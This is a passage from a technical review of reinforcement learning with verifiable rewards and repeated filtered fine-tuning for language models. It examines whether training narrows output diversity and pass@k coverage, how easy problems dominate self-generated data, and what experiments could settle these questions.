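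### What a perfect KL penalty would do

Adding a penalty for drift from the base model changes the ideal result. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) and Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, derive the exact optimum:

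new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

All correct answers have the same reward, so they get the same multiplier and the ratios among their probabilities don't change. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the probabilities of the two correct answers rise from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.25, and the ratio is still 2.

The exact optimum assumes that rewards are available for every possible answer during training. In practice, they are available only for the answers the model samples. Gai and colleagues represent this by setting every answer's reward to 0 until the base model produces it and a judge accepts it. A correct answer with base probability p then gets its boost with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of samples. Likelier correct answers therefore have a better chance of a boost, which is the paper's selection-bias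 proposition. With eight samples, the chance is 83% for the answer at 0.2 and 57% for the one at 0.1.

| Correct answers found in eight samples | Chance | Probability of the first answer afterwards | Probability of the second answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 46% | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 37% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Only the second | 11% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 6% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

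In more than a third of cases, the second answer loses over half its probability even though it is correct. Its chance of appearing in the next eight samples then falls from 57% to about 30%. Over repeated rounds, missing an answer early therefore makes the model more likely to miss it again.

Gai and colleagues describe a second bias, which they call reinforcement bias. When training has access to every correct answer, each one's probability rises in proportion to its previous value. Proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so this bias cannot by itself reduce variety among them. In their model, the uneven sampling causes that reduction.

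### Collapse in controlled simulations

Lochab and colleagues tested the process in a simulation small enough to track every probability. The model chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, from three starting conditions, with five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Winner across five runs | Variety among correct outputs at the end |
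|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the likeliest output, every time | 16% of the maximum |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the likeliest output, every time | 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | one output in three runs, each of the others in one | collapsed in every run |

Entropy measures variety here, and it is highest when all three outputs are equally likely. When entropy is at 16% of its maximum, one output typically has about 96% of the probability assigned to correct outputs. The total success rate stayed high throughout, so someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

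The most informative condition starts with three equally likely answers. With exact average updates, they would stay equally likely. But eight samples cannot divide evenly among three answers, and after the first uneven group the most likely answer begins to pull ahead. Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. GRPO concentrates more strongly than the standard urn, where the colours settle at random shares and none disappears.

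They call the collapse irreversible once an answer is too rare to appear in a typical group. Such an answer still turns up occasionally, but by then the model usually succeeds on every attempt, so the group gives GRPO no signal and, in practice, the answer stays rare.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, reached similar results with a small classifier. They trained it for 500 steps on one input, a Persian cat, for which both "Cat" and "Persian" counted as correct. It always ended up using only one label, and early sampling noise decided which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Normalised advantages like GRPO's slowed it more than raw rewards did. Momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones, made the classifier collapse sooner, within 20 steps, because it kept amplifying the first random imbalance between the labels.

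### When missing a sample does damage

Fan and colleagues also ask when a correct answer that does not appear in a group loses probability. They call training moderate sharpening if every correct answer becomes at least as likely as before, and over-sharpening if any becomes less likely. With unlimited samples, the KL-penalised optimum always gives moderate sharpening. For a group of G samples, they derive

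new probability ∝ old probability × exp(N_i A_i / (βG))

where N_i counts how often answer i appeared and A_i is its advantage. They present this as the optimum for the group, but their proof drops a factor of one over the answer's probability. As a result, the formula does not approach their own unlimited-sample optimum as groups grow. It does correctly describe one gradient step of size 1/β in a softmax model, which is enough for their main point.

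If an answer does not appear in the group, N_i is zero and its logit stays the same. Its probability changes only because all the probabilities must sum to 1, and it falls when the sampled correct answers are more likely than the sampled wrong ones. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and another has a probability of 0.1. A group of eight contains the first answer twice and six wrong answers, each with a probability of at most 0.1, but not the second correct answer. A small step then lowers the second answer's probability. If all six failures are instead the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.7, the step raises the second answer's probability, because the wrong answer loses more probability than the first correct answer gains.

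This kind of suppression should be worst on problems the model already handles well, or where its mistakes are scattered. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a hard problem, its answers may become more varied at first.

### From one problem to others

This concentration does not lower pass@k on the problem itself, so coverage can fall only if the effect reaches other problems. Song, Kempe and Munos argued that it does, and Fan and colleagues propose a mechanism they call semantic coupling. When the model represents two problems similarly, an update that makes an answer more likely on the first also makes it more likely on the second, even when that answer is wrong there.

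They demonstrated this by training the classifier only on Persian cats and checking its accuracy on Siamese cats. That accuracy fell sharply, and it fell faster when the researchers made the two breeds' descriptions more similar or used larger groups. Larger groups therefore delayed collapse on the trained input in one test but sped up the loss of accuracy on a similar, untrained input in the other. Each breed's description was a list of four hand-picked numbers, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in a language model.

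Fan and colleagues assume that gradients for related problems are aligned, and in their account this alignment spreads the collapse. In the ray interference that Schaul and colleagues describe, by contrast, the weak task declines because the two tasks' gradients conflict.

### Predictions and doubtful assumptions

The equations lead to several testable predictions. If ray interference drives the losses, problems with low success rates should get worse while easier ones improve, then recover if training continues long enough. Researchers would need to track problems individually, because a recovery would be hard to see in an average over thousands of them. Supplying correct answers from another source should help the weak problems most, because it removes the extra factor of u. Within a problem, repeated runs from nearly equal starting points should settle on different solutions. The loss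 of variety should slow and then stop once the model succeeds almost every time.

Whether large models behave this way depends first on whether practice on one task helps or hurts another. The bandit's two tasks must conflict because they need opposite actions, but mathematics problems often need the same skills. If the cosine were +1/2, the weak task at 0.05 would improve at 0.0145, about three times as fast as from its own practice alone. The strong task would then help the weak one, consistent with the curriculum view. Fan and colleagues found consistently positive alignment for pairs of school-level problems in a small Qwen model. They measured it on logits, though, and raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Schaul and colleagues themselves stress that tasks can help one another and that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus.

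The within-problem derivation also treats each complete answer as a separate option with its own logit. A language model builds answers from tokens, and two solutions to the same problem may share most of their steps, so reinforcing one can make the other more likely even if the other is never sampled. Lochab and colleagues partly allow for this by letting each option stand for a whole strategy, but their equations still give each strategy an independent logit.

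Grouping answers into strategies raises another difficulty because some strategies succeed more often than others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives what happens when a model chooses among strategies with different average rewards, using a KL penalty that measures divergence in the other direction. Suppose the best strategy starts with half the probability and succeeds 10 percentage points more often than any other. With β = 0.01, the exact optimum puts at least 95% of the probability on that strategy. This concentration comes from the training objective itself, not from sampling. A user with a single attempt might even want it.

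The exact KL optimum also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a much more limited kind of model, which chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. Even with a KL penalty, training drove entropy towards zero for all eight randomly generated base models, while almost every output became valid. Another model of the same kind came much closer to the target distribution by the paper's main measure, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. Large language models are far more flexible, so the problem may be milder for them. Experiments with a small Qwen model in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) suggest that a KL penalty can preserve variety but lowers accuracy, by an amount that differs greatly between tasks.

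Both theories of how problems affect one another also treat a quantity as fixed when training can change it. The cosine in the bandit is always −1/2, and Fan and colleagues treat the similarity between problems as constant over a small step. A large network keeps changing its internal features as it learns, so two problems that help each other at the start may not do so later. The theory in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which covers training in which the model rewards itself without an answer key, ran into this difficulty. It includes a protective coupling between problems that can stop additional training data from causing collapse. Its predictions underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The researchers measured the coupling during training and found that feature learning had weakened the protection.

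## The case that wasted updates hide real gains

The best-known evidence that success-driven training narrows full-sized language models comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues inferred that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

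Chen and colleagues accept the decline but disagree with the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that misallocated updates, which they call overtraining, cause losses that outnumber the real gains and so hide them.

### Base models overtake at large k

Most of the mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had already trained each model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH. Yue and colleagues tested them on six benchmarks, with k up to 128 on most of the larger ones and up to 1,024 on two small competition sets. As k increased, the base models overtook their trained versions on all six. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures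 showed the same crossover.

To see how the loss develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. Chance could easily explain the one problem that only the trained model solved.

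A further argument uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, much like the answers the base model tends to write, and concluded that the base model could have produced them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test covered two problems with 16 answers each, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.2 each. They raise the perplexity by less than 2%, but the base model would make all ten choices only once in about ten million attempts.

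By contrast, a 7B model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model as k grew. So a network of that size can learn to solve problems outside its base model's coverage. Yue and colleagues blame RLVR's dependence on the model's own samples for its failure to expand that coverage.

Their table also contains a hint of the rival explanation. After 150 steps, the model had reached 82% of its eventual gain in pass@1 but only 15% of its eventual loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

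### One success in eight is already enough

Chen and colleagues apply the earlier formula for how fast pass@k rises with p, k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 256, the rate is 256 for a problem with a success rate of zero, but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ for one with a success rate of 1/8, because pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. A typical RLVR run draws eight rollouts per problem, so the smallest observed success rate above zero is 1/8. Judged by coverage, then, further training on a problem is pointless after a single correct rollout, and Chen and colleagues call any such update overtraining.

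One success in eight does not prove that the true rate is 1/8. The hardest of the three Codex problems described earlier had a success rate of 0.005. Eight attempts at it would include a success about 4% of the time, yet its pass@256 is only 72%, which leaves room for improvement. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging over every success rate that could have produced the observed count, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand. The expected value of a small gain is then 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one, and below 0.01 after two or more. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which most of the value lies in problems with no observed success. Chen and colleagues use weights of this kind to choose problems in their training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating.

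In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 7,500 MATH problems. Problems with seven or eight correct rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on held-out MATH problems stayed at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average pass@1 barely changed between epochs 5 and 20, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, and average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

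The choice of algorithm makes the waste look larger than it would be in many systems. The final scores match the paper's results for REINFORCE, a simpler method that keeps updating on a problem even when all eight rollouts are correct. GRPO gets no signal from such a problem, so it would skip many of these updates. But GRPO lost coverage too, with pass@256 on a 500-problem test falling by 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for REINFORCE.

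Saturation explains why an update on a solved problem cannot help coverage, but not why it does harm. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to sharpening, the self-reinforcing concentration described in the previous section, which lowers coverage only if it spreads to other problems. Their view therefore relies on the same mechanism as the self-reinforcement view. The two views differ over whether the harm is built into learning from successes or comes from training too long on the wrong problems.

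### Problems gained and lost

If the total hides gains, tracking individual problems should reveal them. Chen and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the base model for each of 976 held-out problems. The model solved 711 problems at least once and never solved the other 265. They then repeated the test at six points during training.

At epoch 2, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The overtraining account predicts this early peak and later decline.

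Many of these changes could be luck, since a problem with a very low success rate may yield one correct answer in one batch of 256 and none in the next. If the rate has not changed, a lone success is equally likely to fall in either batch, but five successes would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. Sorting the epoch-20 results by number of correct answers gives a better idea of how many changes were real.

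| Correct answers out of 256 from the model that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

By the strictest of these standards, the model lost about ten problems for each one it gained.

Testing the untrained base model a second time would have been a useful control. Going from 128 to 256 attempts raised its coverage by 3.4 points on OlympiadBench, 4.3 on MinervaMath and 10.1 on AIME 2025, or about 38 problems in total, so another 256 attempts would probably have solved a few dozen of the 265 without any training. The 70 problems gained by epoch 2 look like more than luck, but the 38 left at epoch 20 may be mostly luck. Across all six tests, 11 of the 265 problems reached at least five correct answers at some point. So there is evidence of real gains, but they are small compared with the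 losses.

### Training on one kind of problem at a time

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of the model, each updated only on problems with a particular number of correct rollouts (zero, one, four or eight out of eight). Training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

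This is the strongest evidence for the view that wasted updates hide real gains, because it shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce coverage. But the versions differ in more than which problems they use. When all eight rollouts are wrong, the update can only make wrong answers less likely, and when all eight are correct, it can only make correct answers more likely. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training on solved problems from the effect of reinforcing successes.

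Other results in the same paper suggest that the second cause matters by itself. REINFORCE lowered the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 78.5% to 68.7%. A variant that trained on the same problems but cut the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3 ended at about 74%, recovering around half of the loss. Suppressing a wrong answer frees probability for all the other answers, including rare correct ones, while reinforcing a correct answer takes probability away from other answers.

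The group with zero successes also often includes problems like the earlier example, which has a success rate of 0.05 and a pass@256 of practically 1. Much of the training on "unsolved" problems may therefore have gone to problems the model could already solve with enough attempts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. They also ran each method only once, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs.

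### Longer training and recombined skills

Results in *ProRL* suggest that long training alone doesn't destroy coverage. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) extended reinforcement learning well beyond the usual length on a varied set of tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model from which the penalty measures drift. The trained model beat its base model across a wide range of k and solved some problems on which the base model failed at every attempt. They changed the length, tasks and penalty together, so the results don't show which of these protected coverage. The KL penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Yue and colleagues added a small one to their own GRPO run, pass@1 barely changed and pass@128 came out much lower.

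In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way that training on problems a model can solve could help it solve ones it can't. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises that probability to 0.7⁵, or 17%. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve in a handful of attempts a problem it almost never solved before.

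They tested this with four invented algebra systems, which the models could not have memorised. One adds three-letter codes by treating letters as numbers, so that ACZ plus BBC gives BDB, with Z wrapping round to the start of the alphabet. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, and were then tested on problems requiring two to five operations in a row. Of the problems the untrained models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on individual steps also predicted its success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

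The result gives the curriculum view a concrete mechanism, since practice on easy parts brought harder combinations within reach. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, a sign of negative interference, while the Qwen models mostly avoided this. The setting is also favourable because each hard problem combines only operations the models had practised, whereas a hard competition problem may need an idea that none of the easier ones contains.

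Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the five-step example, the untrained model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would usually record the model as unable to solve the problem, while Yue and colleagues, at their largest number of attempts, would usually record it as able. The same training could therefore count as creating an ability in the first study and sharpening an existing one in the second.

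### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a base model lacks. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the original and trained models on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They first tested the idea that RLVR merely sharpens the base model. They used power sampling, which makes likely answers even more likely by raising each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescaling. It gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems, and on an easier benchmark it recovered 18% of the improvement from training. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sharpening account, although power sampling favours likely answers whether or not they are correct, while RLVR favours the correct ones.

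Next they built a hybrid in which both models read the same partial answer at every step. If their top choices for the next token agreed, the base model sampled the token as usual. If they disagreed, the hybrid used the trained model's top choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer, and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

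Some of those choices were trivial. The trained model always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same was enough alone to recover 35% of the gain, so the base model was evidently already capable of that part of the improvement. The trained model also had a habit of writing "Wait", but imitating it with a fixed rule that inserted the word after certain headings cut pass@1 to 4.5%, so the timing of the choices seems to matter.

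A larger set of samples showed what happened to coverage.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The hybrid kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and solved more problems. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Using the trained model for 92% of whole answers and the base model for the rest gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid but a pass@256 of only 61.5%, so the hybrid's higher pass@256 came from mixing the two models within an answer. An 8B pair showed a similar pattern.

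This supports part of the overtraining view. The trained model had learned choices that were more useful than its own coverage score suggested. But Zhang and colleagues say the result does not prove that RLVR creates solutions the base model could never produce. The hybrid also runs two models at every step, so its 256 attempts use more compute than 256 attempts by either model alone.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no loss of coverage when they followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. However, pass@256 was measured on only 128 problems, so the increase amounts to three problems, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training. They also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect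 them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that training had not changed how the model represents such errors. Bangera and Gupta take this as support for sharpening, but the support is narrow, because a model could learn new ways of combining steps without representing a wrong sum any differently.

### Does pass@256 measure competence?

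Both sides rely on pass@k at large k, which lucky guesses can inflate. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be lucky. Zhang and colleagues counted 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts from their base model and 8.0 from the trained one. Guessing could therefore inflate the base model's coverage more than the trained model's.

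Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems whose answers a model could guess, they found sound solutions to five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained one. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not explain most of the base model's successes. The programming results are stronger evidence. The base models overtook the trained ones there too, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

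Formatting can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A base model may find the right number but not write it in the form the checking program requires. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute some of the early improvement from RLVR to better presentation of answers the model could already work out.

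The sampling settings also affect which solutions the test can find. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held about 5% of the probability. A solution that needs one of those tokens cannot appear in the test, however many attempts the model gets. Without a cutoff, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so "the base model could have produced it" would be true of any solution. The statement is meaningful only for a given number of attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this and consider only numbers that are practical today.

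Pass@256 is best read as a measure of what a model can find when someone can easily check many attempts. That is a real competence in programming or formal proof, and it matters for further training because a model trained on its own outputs can learn only from the successes it samples. Pass@256 gives little evidence of whether a user can rely on a single answer.

### Progress at the frontier

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the strongest systems have advanced quickly with the help of reinforcement learning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a horizon of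 up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

AI models' abilities remain uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff also asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

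Self-selection is only one possible explanation for the rapid progress and the gaps. A model that learns from its own successes should do best where success is frequent and easy to check. But the gaps could also reflect the choice of training tasks, a lack of reliable rewards for judgement, or the greater difficulty of some tasks, and the progress could come from larger models, better pretraining data, or solutions written by people and other models.

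Outsiders can't separate these causes, because the leading companies do not publish their full training recipes or release intermediate models. Even privileged access only partly helps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The frontier results show that training recipes that include reinforcement learning can produce very capable models, but not whether those models lost coverage during training or whether their developers had to work to prevent it.

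### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement by agreeing on a definition of "new ability" before they train. They might require a success rate below 0.001 before training and above 0.1 afterwards. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 attempts per problem, all of them failures, which is far more than the 128 or 256 attempts in most of these studies. Researchers should also run the untrained model on the whole test twice, to measure how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance. If many problems then met the standard, and checks confirmed that the reasoning in their solutions was sound, the claim that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent would no longer be plausible.

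Finding the cause of the losses would take a different experiment. Problems that a model solves about half the time supply both correct and incorrect rollouts, so researchers could train one copy only on the successes and another only on the failures, with updates of equal size. Both copies would be overtraining by Chen and colleagues' definition. If both lost coverage, that would point to the choice of problems. If only the copy trained on successes did, the cause would be the reinforcement of successes, and moving updates to harder problems would not remove it.

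Researchers could also extend a standard run well past 20 epochs to look for a recovery. Ray interference predicts one, while the overtraining account gives no reason to expect it. To tell a slow recovery from a permanent loss, they would need several runs, larger models and saved copies of the model from every stage.

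## Whether easy problems crowd out hard ones in repeated filtered fine-tuning

Easy problems crowd out hard ones only if adding answers to easy problems makes the model worse at hard problems than it would otherwise be. Filtered fine-tuning gives easy problems far more weight than hard ones, but that alone doesn't show crowding out. The model may keep failing a hard problem because it has too few correct answers to that problem to train on, whatever else is in the data.

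### Hints for failed problems

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the best-known version of the loop, had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write one solution to each problem. It repeated filtered fine-tuning until accuracy stopped rising, restarting from the original model each round. The paper reported that the loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because failed attempts gave the model nothing to train on. To get training data from the failed problems, it showed the model each correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. It then left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

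They tested this on addition, where GPT-J at first solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. Without hints, the model learned in stages, doing badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy reached 32% after a single round. The staged progress supports the curriculum view, since the model learned longer sums even though its early data must have been almost entirely one-digit sums. But this depended on light training at the start. The model overfitted to one-digit addition when it trained without hints for 300 steps in the first round instead of the usual 40.

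Elsewhere, hints helped more when they produced usable solutions to more of the training problems. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, they raised the share of training questions with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, hints supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without.

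Zelikman and colleagues kept at most one solution per problem in each round, so an easy problem could not be counted several times, though a hard one could still be missing from the data. Later versions that keep every correct answer also count easy problems several times.

### Gains that stop after the third round

Tong and colleagues found in *DART-Math* (2024) that collecting a model's correct answers as training data favours easy problems, and Wu, Li and Liu reported that gains level off after a few rounds. Ding and colleagues then followed the imbalance between easy and hard problems over repeated rounds in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, most of the gain came in the first round and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models fell below their first-round accuracy. On MATH, the models' own correct solutions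 covered fewer hard problems than the original dataset did. Ding and colleagues concluded that the shrinking supply of hard problems limits how far repeated fine-tuning can improve a model.

The first round trains the model on the worked solutions supplied with the dataset, so the large early gain comes from outside material. The model does not train on its own answers until round two. Each round also restarts from the original model, so if the model gets one or two attempts per problem, a smaller set of its own solutions replaces the full supplied set. That could lower accuracy even if the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same.

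Their main experiment, with eight samples per problem, allows a rough comparison by difficulty because GSM8K is much easier than MATH. The table compares accuracy after training on the supplied solutions with accuracy at the end of the loop.

| Model | GSM8K, supplied solutions | GSM8K, after the loop | MATH, supplied solutions | MATH, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 31.3% | 33.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
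| Llama3-8B | 57.5% | 59.1% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 60.7% | 68.9% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

Only Llama3-8B improved on the easier set and got worse on the harder one, as we would expect if easy problems crowded out hard ones. Its loss on the harder set was about 160 of 5,000 test problems, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. Two of the other models improved on both sets, and Mistral-7B got worse on both.

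### Shorter answers to harder problems

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of models that take both images and text. The "Matthew effect" is sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. The researchers ran five rounds of self-improvement on geometry problems, mostly with Qwen2-VL-7B, and sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty. Level 1, the easiest, made up 51.1% of the self-generated training data, while level 5 was almost absent.

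Extra sampling helped only at first. After one round, the model trained with 16 samples per problem scored 3.89 percentage points higher than the one trained with four, a gap of about 31 problems on the 797-problem test set. After five rounds, it scored 0.39 points lower, a gap of about 3 problems, which is too small to show that the advantage had reversed. The loop as a whole raised accuracy from 23.7% to about 43%.

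The most worrying result is that the model's answers to hard problems became its shortest. Between the first and last rounds, the average answer to a level-5 problem shrank by 56.5%, to 136 tokens, while answers to level-1 problems stayed about the same length. If the model had merely picked up a terse style from the easy examples, its answers to hard problems should have approached the length of its answers to easy ones, rather than becoming shorter.

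A more likely cause is that the filter accepts guesses. Some of the training answers had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning, and a larger share of the correct answers to hard problems are lucky guesses. After training, Qwen2-VL made fewer mistakes on the test set, but the number of wrong answers without reasoning rose from 4 to 36. When Guo and colleagues removed answers without reasoning from a variant of the loop that also trained on the model's corrections of its own mistakes, average accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. This suggests that the quality of the answers to hard problems matters as well as their number.

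### Shares and counts

Guo and colleagues also found that problems the model solved on every attempt took up a growing share of the training data, while problems it solved on one attempt in four took up a shrinking share. They interpret this as a rich-get-richer effect, but a model that is improving at everything would produce the same trend, because problems it once solved only occasionally would become problems it solves every time.

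| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved four times out of four | 20 | 50 |
| Problems solved once | 20 | 20 |
| Problems never solved | 60 | 30 |
| Share of data from fully solved problems | 80% | 91% |
| Share of data from problems solved once | 20% | 9% |

The share of training data from problems solved once has fallen by more than half, yet the number of such problems is unchanged and the number of unsolved problems has halved. The model may not have become worse at any problem. The trend appears because problems are grouped by the current model's success, so a problem leaves the weak group as soon as the model gets better at it.

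Fixed difficulty levels avoid this, but the levels in this study have a different flaw. Guo and colleagues assigned them by how often the same base model solved each problem in 64 attempts, so level 1 was bound to supply the most correct answers at the start. If the average success rate was about 0.24, in line with the base model's test score, a success rate of only 0.6 on level 1 would be enough for it to supply half of the first round's data. The MATH levels that Ding and colleagues used avoid this circularity because they come with the dataset. But any model that does better on easy problems will still produce data skewed towards them.

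Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, counted how often training used each problem. Over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions, it used hard problems once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-used quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 91.2% of those in the most-used quarter were still in theirs. So the neglect lasts for several rounds. But the quarters only rank problems against each other, so some problems would still be in the bottom quarter even if training used all of them more often.

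In the version of STaR that Koh et al. studied, each round trains on a fixed number of correct answers drawn at random, so an extra answer to an easy problem can take the place of an answer to a hard one. Ding et al. and Guo et al. train once on every correct answer. In their setups, an extra answer to an easy problem adds an update without removing any answers to hard problems, so it can do harm only if the update itself makes the model worse at hard problems.

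### Accuracy on hard problems

Accuracy on hard problems is the best measure of whether the model is losing ability on them. Guo and colleagues found that the ordinary loop substantially improved Qwen2-VL's accuracy on hard problems, even though these were scarce in the training data. The gain depended on the images, so the model was not just getting better at guessing from the text.

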